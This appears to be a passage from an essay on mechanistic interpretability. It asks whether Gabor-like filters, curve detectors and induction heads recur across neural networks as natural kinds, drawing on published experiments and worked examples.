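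The evidence from the largest survey, Gavrikov and Keuper's *CNN Filter DB* (2022), is more mixed. They collected more than 1.4 billion filters from 647 publicly available models, covering 11 tasks and 71 datasets. They described each filter as a mixture of a few basic patterns and compared the mixtures across models. Differences between tasks and between types of image were mostly small. Retraining one small network on the same data with different seeds produced almost the same distribution of filters each time. But among image classifiers, the early layers varied more between models than most of the later layers did, the opposite of what we would expect if the first layer were the most universal.

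This is weaker evidence against Gabor filters than it seems. Gavrikov and Keuper collected only three-by-three filters, whereas a standard ResNet for ImageNet has seven-by-seven filters in its first layer. The survey therefore leaves out many of the layers where Gabor filters are easiest to see. It also measures the overall distribution of filters, which could differ between two layers because one has more edge detectors, even if both have many.

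Some newer designs lack the classic kind of first layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and multiplies each by a learned matrix, which amounts to applying a set of filters at widely spaced positions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this design in 2020 and displayed the main patterns of variation among these filters, some of which look like gratings and blobs. This doesn't show that any individual filter is a Gabor filter, because many shapeless filters can add up to a grating.

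### Gabor filters or Gaussian derivatives

ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, also begins by cutting the image into patches. Its later layers contain depthwise filters. Each is applied to a single channel of the previous layer's output, and a separate step mixes the channels. *Unveiling the Unseen* sorted millions of depthwise filters from various models into a few clusters. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, by Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, found that even the filters in deep layers were general across datasets. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* reduced the set to eight filters. Networks that used only these eight, frozen, were over 80% accurate on ImageNet.

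Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, model these filters as a Gaussian blob, a sharpening filter and several derivatives of a Gaussian, which measure how quickly brightness changes in one direction. They do not use the Gabor function. When they replaced a ConvNeXt network's learned filters with these idealised ones, the network was almost as accurate as before.

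A derivative of a Gaussian is localised and has an orientation, but it has one dark side and one bright side instead of repeated stripes. On a small grid, it can be impossible to distinguish from a Gabor function. In the three-by-three example above, x × exp(−(x² + y²)/2), which is the derivative of a Gaussian with its sign flipped, gives exactly the same nine weights as the Gabor function. The two functions differ on a larger grid, where the Gabor weight two pixels to the right of the centre is zero and the other is 0.27.

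The eight filters also lack the range of orientations found in a classic first layer. Lindeberg and colleagues model them with derivatives along the horizontal and vertical axes of the grid. The derivative in any other direction is a weighted sum of these two, so a network that can freely mix its channels can compute the derivative at 45 degrees without a separate filter. "Localised and oriented" therefore projects to a wider range of designs than "Gabor-like, with many orientations" does.

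### Efficient codes for photographs

Researchers found a reason for such filters well before modern image classifiers existed. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked how to describe patches of natural images as sums of a few basic patterns. They wrote a patch I(x, y) as a sum of patterns φᵢ(x, y), each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ, and minimised

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + β Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

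The outer sum in the first term runs over the pixels, so this term measures how badly the description fits the patch. In the second term, S is a function such as the absolute value, which penalises using many patterns at once, and β sets the strength of that penalty. A computer finds the best coefficients for each patch, adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce E, and repeats this over many patches. The patterns start out random and end up localised, oriented and band-limited.

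For example, suppose one half of an eight-by-eight-pixel patch is bright (1) and the other is dark (0). If each pattern is a single pixel, 32 patterns need a coefficient of 1, and the penalty with S(a) = |a| is 32. If one pattern matches the edge exactly and has the same vector length as a single-pixel pattern, it needs only one coefficient of √32, so the penalty is about 5.7. Photographs contain many short edges, so patterns shaped like them lower the penalty.

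Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski reached a similar result in 1997 using independent component analysis. They treated each patch x as a mixture of unknown sources and looked for a matrix W that makes the outputs u = Wx as statistically independent as possible. Each row of W is a filter, and the filters learned from natural scenes were edge detectors.

Independence is a stronger condition than having uncorrelated outputs. If the outputs in u are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the same is true of the outputs in Ru for any rotation R. Infinitely many sets of filters therefore remove the correlations equally well, and most of them look nothing like Gabor filters. Sparseness or independence is needed to pick out the localised, oriented ones.

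These derivations show that optimizing for an efficient code of photographs produces Gabor-like filters. Classifiers aren't trained to find such a code, so the derivations alone can't explain why classifiers learn the same filters.

### Waves from symmetry

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a certain kind of network gives the same output when any of a group of symmetries transforms its input, then its weights must be waves, or the equivalent of waves for that group.

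Suppose the input is a ring of d numbers and the symmetry is shifting them round the ring. A filter with weight e^(−2πikx/d) at position x is a wave in complex numbers. Shifting the input by s places multiplies the filter's response by e^(−2πiks/d), which has size 1, so only the phase of the response changes. If the rest of the network uses only the size, the output is the same after every shift. Marchetti and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, waves are the only filters that give this invariance.

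The theorem fits networks that learn modular addition, which also use waves, better than it fits Gabor filters. Its waves fill the whole input, and Marchetti and colleagues say that localised filters such as Gabors fall outside the theory. It also assumes complex-valued weights, which ordinary networks don't have. In their experiments, they trained networks on random noise and recovered the structure of small groups, without using images. Symmetry may help to explain why first-layer filters contain waves, but the envelope that localises them needs another explanation.

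### Training on random labels

One way to test whether the task affects the filters a network learns is to train it on random labels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) did this with natural images in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, so a picture of a frog might be labelled a ship. Such a network can only memorise its examples, so nothing in its first layer can be there because it helps to recognise what the images show.

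Maennel and colleagues compared the network's filters with the principal components of small image patches, the patterns that account for most of the variation among the patches. In natural images these are roughly waves, from coarse to fine. They proved for an idealised case that training on random labels aligns the principal components of the filters with those of the patches. The proof relies on symmetry. If the initial weights favour no direction and the labels carry no information, only the images can give the filters a preferred direction.

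Experiments with real photographs gave the same result. Networks that first trained on random labels also often learned a later task faster. In a simple network, Maennel and colleagues recovered almost all of this gain by sampling new random filters with the same variances and correlations as the learned ones.

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, then measured how sensitive a first layer is to each principal component, and called the result the layer's energy profile. Trained networks were most sensitive to components of intermediate fineness, whereas networks with random weights were about equally sensitive to all of them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs, the profiles had a correlation of 0.99 between networks with different seeds, 0.87 between two different architectures, and 0.90 between networks trained on true labels and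 those trained on random labels.

To explain this, they derived a formula for a simplified network with no nonlinear steps. If s is the strength of a component in the image patches, η the size of each training step and t the number of steps, then the network's sensitivity to that component is roughly proportional to

|1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ| / s

Suppose the coarse, medium and fine components have strengths 10, 1 and 0.1, and η is 0.005. After 200 steps, the sensitivities are in the ratio 0.10 : 0.63 : 0.10. Training has had time to fit the coarse component, which gets a low weight because it is so strong in the images, but has barely begun to fit the fine one. Sensitivity therefore peaks at the medium component without any assumption about which components help to recognise objects.

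Profiles from real networks matched the formula closely, with correlations of 0.90 or more, although Chowers and Weiss chose the value of t that fitted best. Two experiments that changed the suspected cause provide better evidence. When they amplified one component in every image, the learned profile changed as the formula predicted. When they relabelled the images according to how much of one component each contained, the profile no longer resembled the one for random labels, and the correlation fell to about zero. The task can therefore shape the first layer, but it usually has little effect because a patch a few pixels wide reveals almost nothing about whether the picture shows a dog.

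Neither study shows that random labels produce Gabor filters. If a layer has a vertical filter a and a horizontal filter b, replacing them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 leaves the energy profile unchanged, but neither new filter has a single orientation. Maennel and colleagues say that the alignment they found is "visually non-obvious" in individual filters. The random-label results explain which frequencies the layer responds to. Sparse coding explains the shape of the filters, but for a different kind of training. The missing step is a proof that ordinary training on photographs favours sparse or independent outputs as well as less correlated ones.

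### Where the filters fail to form

If image statistics and gradual training cause the filters, changing either should weaken or remove them. In the simplest case, the first layer stays frozen at its random starting weights and never develops Gabor filters. Training on images of pure noise should have a similar effect, because the formula gives a flat profile when every component is equally strong.

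Many successful networks use first-layer filters that are only three by three, too small to fit several stripes. Chowers and Weiss found the usual energy profile in such networks, so some properties in the cluster appear even where the full Gabor shape can't.

Evidence on unusual images is harder to interpret. In Gavrikov and Keuper's survey, models trained on medical scans stood out mainly because many of their filters were close to zero. This was most extreme in the last 80% of the network's depth, so it is weak evidence about the first layer. Models trained on computer-generated fractals also differed somewhat. The clearest outliers were GAN discriminators, which learn to tell real images from generated ones. Even after successful training, their filters were distributed much like random weights. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that by then the generated images are so good that the discriminator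 can no longer tell them from real ones. If so, training on images isn't always enough to produce structured filters, and the training signal matters too.

None of these comparisons directly tested whether Gabor filters were absent. A cleaner experiment would train the same architecture, with large first-layer filters, separately on photographs, medical scans, fractals and noise, then fit a Gabor function to each first-layer filter.

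### The best case so far, and perhaps a cheap one

Gabor-like filters are the strongest case so far for expecting a known mechanism in a new model. Their properties occur together across many networks, and researchers have changed the suspected cause of at least the frequency profile and seen the profile change. Researchers can also check whether the cause is present in a new network before looking inside it, by confirming that the network was trained on ordinary photographs, that its first layer was free to learn, and that its filters are large enough to hold a few stripes. Other causes may matter too, but these conditions support a fairly confident prediction.

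But that prediction may not be very informative, because if photographs favour Gabor-like filters, finding them in a hundred networks may mostly show that the networks were trained on photographs. The filters' stripes depend on how the pixels in photographs are arranged. Suppose someone scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way and trains a network whose first-layer neurons each take the whole image as input. The network could learn just as well, but its filters would be scrambled too. They would look like noise, and nobody would call them Gabor filters.

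This doesn't rule out a natural kind, since Boyd allows the sustaining cause to lie outside the members. Necessity alone doesn't explain the filters either, since Chowers and Weiss found that deep networks with a frozen, random first layer did about as well on CIFAR-10 as fully trained ones, because later layers learned to compensate. This may not hold for larger images, as Yosinski and colleagues found that learned early layers beat random ones on ImageNet. The filters recur because of what gradual training does with photographs, so their recurrence depends partly on the networks.

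A more serious worry is that a filter's shape predicts very little else about it. Its response to edges doesn't count on Mill's test, because that follows from its weights. The filters also work for other tasks, which is a further property, but not a distinctive one where random filters do just as well. Even the exact shape may matter little. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) forced the early filters of several networks to follow the Gabor function, and accuracy stayed close to normal. Classifiers of dogs, faces and furniture can all have the same first layer, so we can infer almost nothing from it about what the rest of the network does.

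The case for a natural kind is stronger if its members are whole first layers rather than single filters. Someone who finds a few Gabor-like filters at one orientation can then predict properties of the layer that don't follow from the shape of one filter. The layer should also have colour blobs and Gabor-like filters at other orientations, be most sensitive to intermediate frequencies, and make the responses at neighbouring positions less alike. Chowers and Weiss found that the correlation between points ten pixels apart was above 0.5 in the original images but only about 0.2 after a trained first layer.

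Some of these properties may still have separate causes that happen to coincide in colour photographs. Olshausen and Field used black-and-white images and got oriented filters but no colour blobs, so the blobs belong to the cluster only when the training images are in colour.

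## Curve detectors

Curve detectors sit several layers into a vision model, so researchers can't tell what one does by viewing its weights as an image. They have to measure what it responds to, trace how earlier layers produce that response, and find which later units use it. A curve detector therefore has more properties that could occur together than a first-layer filter does, which makes it a better test of whether learned mechanisms form natural kinds.

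The best-studied curve detectors are ten neurons in the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, at one orientation. An arch and a smile, for instance, differ in orientation by 180 degrees. Olah and colleagues exclude units that respond to whole circles, spirals, S-shapes, straight lines or sharp corners.

### Testing what the neurons respond to

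An OpenAI team that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata spent months studying these neurons. One of their methods was feature visualisation, which repeatedly adjusts an image to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the team also optimised for variety among the images. Everything in such an image is there because it increased the response, so this is good evidence that curves cause the neuron to fire, although it only covers the most extreme responses.

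The team therefore also looked at how one of the neurons responded to ordinary photographs. It fired for about 11% of them. It responded most strongly to curves at the expected orientation, and more weakly to curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Many of the top photographs showed clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. The team traced which earlier neurons had contributed to the response and found that they were the ones responding to the curved edge.

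Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired. Nearly all the images with strong responses contained a suitable curve, but many with weak responses contained none that he could see, and weak responses are far more common. When the images are weighted by response strength, clear and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. The team thinks the true figure is higher, because tracing the neuron's inputs revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They may be right, but this check uses the neuron's own inputs to decide whether the neuron was correct.

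The team used drawings for more control, varying the radius and orientation of simple curves and measuring each neuron's response. Orientation affected the response a great deal, radius much less, and colour hardly at all. Some drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations, so even someone who knows a neuron well can't predict its exact output.

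A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against the orientation of the stimulus. Each curve detector's tuning curve has a single bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation. As the stimulus rotates, one detector's response fades while its neighbour's grows. Together the ten detectors cover the full circle except for a few gaps.

### Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out how the network builds these detectors. The construction takes five layers:

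1. Gabor-like filters detect edges. Most come in pairs with opposite signs, one for each arrangement of the dark and bright sides.
2. Units that combine both members of a pair detect an edge whichever side is dark.
3. Other units join short edges end to end into lines and very small curves.
4. Early curve detectors combine these into larger curves. They also respond weakly to the opposite orientation, so one that prefers arches responds a little to smiles.
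5. The full curve detectors combine the early ones.

The fifth step is the easiest to see in the weights. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early detector to each full one. If the two have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the full detector responds most when small curves line up along a larger one. If their orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative.

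The negative weights can remove the weak response to the opposite orientation. Suppose the early arch detector gives 1 for an arch and 0.3 for a smile, the early smile detector does the reverse, and the full arch detector subtracts the second from the first. An arch then gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and a smile gives 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which the network turns into zero. The full detectors in InceptionV1 do lack this weak response. The pattern of weights also rotates with the detector's orientation, so anyone who understands the arch detector mostly understands the other nine.

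Cammarata and colleagues checked their understanding of the circuit by building it themselves. A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers (Olah 2020, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*). When they tested the artificial and learned detectors on drawn curves, the responses were approximately the same across a range of radii and orientations.

The copy shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves much as InceptionV1 does, but not that the learned neurons use only this algorithm. Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and drawings are a fairly easy test because they lack the fur, shadows and clutter of photographs.

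### What has been checked elsewhere

A detector's response to curves doesn't count toward Mill's test, because researchers use that response to identify the detectors. The team compared few of the other properties in the cluster across models.

| Property | Evidence in InceptionV1 | Evidence in other models |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to curves at one orientation over a range of radii | Photographs, drawings and feature visualisation | Pictures of similar units in several classifiers |
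| Belongs to a family that covers all orientations | Rotated photographs and drawings | Rotated copies of some features in every photograph-trained model the team studied |
| Is excited by earlier curves at the same orientation and inhibited by opposing ones | Weights and the hand-built copy | Not compared |
| Feeds detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes | Weights | Not compared |
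| Responds to short lines perpendicular to the curve | Feature visualisation | Seen in many models, including some trained on photographs of places |

The last property, which the team calls combing, is that curve detectors respond more strongly to curves with small lines sticking out of them. It is the most surprising property because detecting curves doesn't require it, so a curve detector in another network could easily have lacked it. The team considered several explanations, including the spokes of wheels, the marks on clock faces, and a shortcut in how the circuit works, but didn't settle on one. Combing is therefore a good example of a further property that seems to project before anyone knows why. It isn't distinctive of curve detectors, though, because detectors for lines and for other shapes built from lines have it too.

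The early filters in a convolutional network cover only a few pixels, so any detector of a large curve has to combine their outputs somehow. Finding that a second network also builds its curve detectors from smaller pieces would therefore be less informative than finding that opposing curves inhibit them, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained one network as a test. They forced half of its neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies, then looked for the neuron families they knew from InceptionV1 and found curve detectors. They count this as a successful prediction, and it partly is, because the design forced each of these neurons to have rotated copies but didn't determine that any would detect curves. The test doesn't show whether a network would learn the full range of orientations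 without this constraint. The network was also loosely based on InceptionV1, and they called its accuracy "abysmal".

### The missing detectors

The gaps between the ten neurons' preferred angles suggested that the set was incomplete. Photographs contain curves at every angle, and there is no obvious reason for the network to detect only some of them. But the network might represent the others through a combination of neurons, none of which looks like a curve detector by itself.

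Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such combinations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to describe the first network's activity as a sum of a few patterns:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations at one position in an image and b is a fixed offset. Each dᵢ is a pattern of activity across the neurons, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises both errors in reconstructing x and a large sum of the fᵢ(x), so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each x from only a few patterns. Olshausen and Field made a similar trade-off when they looked for efficient codes for photographs.

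Gorton trained the autoencoder on 5 billion samples of activity and gave it eight times as many features as there were neurons. Some of the features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves at angles where no neuron did.

One neuron in the layer responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two features that each detect one orientation and a leftover feature that responds to both. Gorton suspected that this double feature was a flaw in the method and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. In those, the double feature was weaker and the single ones were stronger.

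This is a small success for treating the family as a kind, since the pattern among the known members pointed to members nobody had seen. But the prediction wasn't very risky, because the OpenAI team had already noticed that the double curve detectors help cover the gaps. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and offers examples without a systematic defence.

The prediction was also narrow. When Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table, he predicted the density of some of the missing elements as well as their existence. An equivalent prediction would be that earlier curve detectors at the same angle excite the new features, that opposing ones inhibit them, and that circle detectors use them. Gorton measured only how the new features respond to images. Because the work was all within InceptionV1, the result supports inference from some members of a family to others in the same network,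 but not to a family in another network.

### Ten detectors or one curve

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the number of curve features in a sparse autoencoder is an artefact of the method, which casts doubt on counting members at all. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder is a single direction, so the autoencoder needs a separate feature for each narrow range of angles. They used a method whose features are blocks of several directions, and one block of 16 directions covered curves at every orientation.

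As a drawn curve rotated 360 degrees, the block's activity traced a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per rotation. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The second wave is the same for an arch and a smile, which are 180 degrees apart. This may explain why some families of features in the network repeat every 180 degrees.

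A simplified version shows how one loop can supply any number of detectors. Suppose the network stores a curve's orientation θ as the two numbers cos θ and sin θ. A neuron can compute

cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ = cos(θ − φ)

and subtract 0.8, so that it fires only for curves within about 37 degrees of φ. Because φ can be any angle, the same two numbers could feed ten detectors or a hundred. On this view Gorton's gaps were places where no neuron happened to have its φ, and the autoencoder filled them because it had features to spare.

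The ten neurons could still be real despite this result, since later layers take their input from neurons and the weights that Cammarata and colleagues traced run between neurons. The block method is also designed to find groups of directions, and Fel's team tested it on artificial data, with known answers, that they had generated from the same assumption. Still, their result is a reason to treat the whole family as the member of the kind, as seemed best for first-layer filters too. It is safer to predict that the next network will represent curves at all orientations than that it will have ten curve neurons.

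### How good is the evidence that they recur?

Olah and colleagues report finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, including the four classifiers they illustrate, InceptionV3, and some plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch. But these were well-known convolutional networks trained on photographs, so they are a convenience sample from a narrow range of possible designs. The published comparison consists of pictures of the units, so readers have to judge the similarity by eye.

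Pictures can mislead researchers about what a neuron detects. In the layer after the ten detectors, the team found a neuron that seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with some confusing extra responses. Photographs showed that it actually detected the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The team learned this only by studying the neuron closely, and no one could study every lookalike in every network that way.

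Vision transformers would be a more demanding test because they don't process images through layers of small sliding filters. Fel and colleagues applied their method to one, DINOv3, and found features for lighting and shadows. But they ran the curve experiment only on InceptionV1, so it still seems unclear whether transformers learn the same curve family. This wouldn't be hard to test, since the same drawings would work on any vision model.

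A sceptic can also object that researchers notice and write about neurons that respond to a single recognisable thing. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars gets less attention, and nobody expects to find the same mixture in another network. If the literature includes only the first kind of neuron, it will make networks look more alike than they are.

Searching many units makes an accidental match more likely. Suppose a network has 200 units in the relevant layers and each has a 2% chance of looking like a curve detector by accident. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, so a single lookalike is poor evidence. The chance of finding ten or more is less than 1%, even before requiring that they cover all the orientations, so a complete family is quite good evidence.

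The best reply to the sceptic is that the OpenAI team tried to go through all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1. They sorted the neurons into families, including the ones they couldn't explain, and Olah estimated that they understood about 80% of early vision. Curve detectors are therefore unlikely to be a few lucky finds among hundreds of unreadable neurons.

The reply is weaker for later layers. Olah estimated that about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons were well understood, which means only about a quarter of the neurons beyond the first five layers were. The estimate also covers a single network, and nobody on the team claimed to have examined AlexNet or VGG19 as thoroughly. Gorton's results support the reply a little, since they suggest that some mixed neurons are combinations of interpretable features, but Gorton chose the examples too.

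The objection weakens the idea of a periodic table of features more than it weakens the case for curve detectors. AlexNet can have curve detectors even if many of its other neurons are unreadable, but a catalogue that claims to describe what networks are made of has to account for those neurons too. Olah mentions one large exception, some networks trained to play Atari games, which seem mostly not to learn meaningful features. For now, the reference class for curve detectors should therefore be convolutional networks trained on photographs.

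## Induction heads

Induction heads are the best of the three candidates for testing whether a mechanism's properties occur together across networks. Researchers have looked for them in dozens of language models, some with billions of weights, but have traced curve detectors closely in only one network. In the smallest of the language models, researchers can also follow the whole computation through the weights.

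### How two heads complete a repeated phrase

Consider the text "Mrs Dalloway bought some flowers and Mrs", and suppose that each word is one token. A transformer keeps a vector for every position, and each head reads these vectors and adds its output to them. Two heads in different layers can work out that "Dalloway" may come next:

1. At "Dalloway", a head in an earlier layer attends to the preceding token and adds a record of it to the vector. That vector now encodes both the current token, "Dalloway", and the previous one, "Mrs". The head does the same at every position, so "bought" gets a record of "Dalloway".
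2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head computes a query from the current token. It compares this query with a key at each earlier position, which it computes from the record of the previous token. The query for "Mrs" matches the key at "Dalloway".
3. The induction head attends to "Dalloway" and raises the probability that the same token comes next.

Researchers write this pattern as A B … A → B. It works for any A and B, so the heads can continue a phrase that never appeared in the training data.

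A little algebra shows why the induction head needs the earlier one. Let a and b be the vectors for A and B, and let P be the matrix that the earlier head applies to whatever it copies. The vector at B is then b + Pa. If Q and K are the induction head's query and key matrices, its score for attending from the second A to B is

aᵀQᵀK(b + Pa) = aᵀQᵀKb + aᵀQᵀKPa

The first term compares A with B, which doesn't help find a repetition. The second compares A with the token before B, and training can set the weights so that this term is large when those two tokens are the same. Without the earlier head, there is only the first term. Researchers call this arrangement composition through keys, or K-composition, because the earlier head's output goes into the later head's keys.

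Suppose the score is 5 at "Dalloway" and 0 at 19 other positions. Each position's share of attention is proportional to e raised to its score, so "Dalloway" gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 19), or about 89%. The head then adds to the logit for "Dalloway", the number that the model converts into a probability. If "Dalloway" had a 1% chance of coming next, adding 3 to its logit raises that chance to about 17%.

The query and key matrices make up the matching part of the head, which determines where the head attends. Two other matrices make up the copying part, which determines what the head does with the token it attends to. The copying part depends on B, but the matching part mostly does not. Since the two parts have separate weights, a head could have one without the other.

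### Scoring the two parts

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, scored the two parts separately with their random-token test. For the prefix-matching score, they repeated 25 tokens four times and averaged a head's attention to the tokens that followed the current token in earlier repeats, so a perfect induction head would score 1.

The copying score is the share of the head's total boost to the logits that goes to the token it attends to, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copies text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying.

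In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues could check both scores against the weights. The scores correlated well with measures of whether the weights match and copy identical tokens. Heads fall along a continuum on both scores, but the team found a clear group of high-scoring heads.

### Thirty-four models and a bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues used these scores to argue for a much broader claim, that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts a text better the more of it there is to go on. They measured how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. (The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it.)

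"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 transformers, each trained once. The smallest had one to six layers of attention heads, with or without the usual layers of neurons in between. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion weights.

In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training. The difference in loss grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token was typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position. In the larger models, this increase happened after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed at the same time, and the model's overall loss curve shows a bump because so many predictions changed. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

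The paper offers six lines of evidence:

1. In-context learning improves sharply while induction heads are forming.
2. Changing the architecture so that induction heads can form more easily brings the improvement forward too.
3. Ablating induction heads in small models greatly reduces in-context learning.
4. Some heads that copy random tokens also do more abstract things, such as helping to translate.
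5. The weights of small models show how induction heads work, and heads that work this way should help with in-context learning.
6. Small and large models look alike on these measurements, so the same explanation may apply to both.

For the second of these, the team let each head blend the key at every position with the key at the one before it:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. The change gives the keys direct access to the previous token, so an induction head no longer needs a partner head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Induction heads therefore depend on a partner head in standard transformers, but the algorithm does not require one.

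The best evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning comes from ablations. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 of them, removing one head at a time from saved snapshots of small models. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The results were harder to interpret in the small models with neurons, because neurons can combine the outputs of several heads. In one of these models, removing a particular induction head had the opposite effect from removing the others, and the team couldn't explain why.

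"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that induction heads are responsible for in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models. For small models with MLP layers, it rates the evidence that induction heads contribute as strong, but the evidence that they account for most in-context learning as only medium. For large models, it reports no ablations and rates the evidence as medium and mainly correlational.

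They also gave reasons for caution. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, so two changes could seem to coincide when one came somewhat earlier. Models might also learn to combine heads across layers in general at this stage. If so, induction heads would form alongside other mechanisms that need several layers, and those mechanisms would cause some of the improvement. This seems more plausible for large models, which have many more heads to combine.

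### Which properties occur together

In its earlier work, the team had found "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together" and called the heads in that cluster induction heads. This is close to Boyd's idea of a kind, although the team was explaining how it had used a label, not proposing a theory of kinds. The evidence for the cluster is uneven.

| Property | Evidence that it occurs with the others |
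|---|---|
| Attends to the token after an earlier match | None needed, since researchers use this to identify the heads |
| Copies the token it attends to | Good in small and large models, with some exceptions in the largest |
| Depends on a previous-token head | Good in small attention-only models, but GPT-2 may also use a different partner |
| Forms early in training | Good, though other circuits may form at about the same time |
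| Sits at a particular depth | Poor |
| Reduces in-context learning when removed | Good in models with up to six layers |

The definition of an induction head also includes copying, but researchers can test copying as a prediction if they select heads by their attention alone. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, especially when the prefix-matching score was high. The exceptions were a few heads, all in models with more than 16 layers, that attended to the right token but had a negative copying score. These exceptions show that matching and copying occur together contingently, as Boyd's account requires.

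Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the partner relation in two-layer attention-only models, in a replication published with the paper. When his team replaced the earlier head's attention with exact attention to the previous token, the model recovered 99% of the performance it would lose without that head. They then replaced the induction head's attention with a simple rule: attend to exact A B … A matches and to the first token. This recovered only about 65%, and letting the rule match two preceding tokens as well as one recovered another 10%. The standard description therefore fits the previous-token head almost perfectly, but the extended rule still leaves out about a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributes, even in these very small models.

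Olsson and colleagues' ablations can't supply the missing evidence about partners in other models. When they removed a head, they froze the attention patterns of all later heads. A previous-token head helps an induction head by changing where the induction head attends, so freezing those patterns hides the effect of removing the partner.

Of the properties of induction heads, depth generalizes worst from small models to larger ones. In the small attention-only models, induction heads formed in the last layer. In models with neurons and five or six layers, they formed more often in the second-to-last layer, and in the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most formed in the first half of the layers. We can safely infer only that the first layer of a standard transformer won't contain any.

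### Heads that copy words instead of tokens

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, removed heads from larger models and found a second group that copies whole words. They took the idea from research on reading. Some patients with brain injuries can no longer sound out words but still understand them, and may read "canary" aloud as "parrot". Psychologists therefore think that people read both by sounding out letters and by recognising whole words. Feucht and colleagues suspected that language models could likewise copy text token by token or by meaning.

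To find token-copying heads, researchers gave a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and recorded each head's output. They then replaced the first half with different tokens, leaving nothing useful to copy, and restored one head's recorded output. If this raised the probability of the correct next token, that head got a high token-copying score.

For the second type, they ended the sequence with a name or word made of several tokens. For example, a model may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". They restored the head's output just before the second "w" and measured whether "ax" became more likely to follow it. A head that raises the probability of a token two steps ahead probably carries information about the whole word. As a check, they repeated this with random tokens in place of a word, and the largest effects were at least three times smaller.

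They tested four models with about 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Pythia. The highest-scoring token-level and concept-level heads hardly overlapped, and the two scores were not correlated. The two types of head also attended to different tokens. When a model was about to copy "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", its token-level heads attended to "window" and its concept-level heads to "ane". Earlier work suggests that models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token.

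The team then removed heads of each type while the models completed lists of ten words. In Llama-2, removing concept-level heads reduced accuracy at translating words and giving synonyms or antonyms, but didn't affect exact copying. Without token-level heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy lists of ordinary English words after either removal, presumably because the remaining heads were enough. Llama-3 and OLMo-2 gave similar results, but the effects of removing token-level heads were less clear in Pythia.

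With 32 token-level heads removed, Llama-2 paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama-3 did the same with code, rewriting a loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

Given these results, we can't infer the effect of removing a mechanism from the mechanism alone, because the effect depends partly on what else the model contains. If a head's attention pattern shows token-level induction, the model is likely to struggle with repeated nonsense text without it, though several such heads may have to be removed before the effect is large. The model may still handle repeated ordinary text well, because another group of heads can perform much of the same function.

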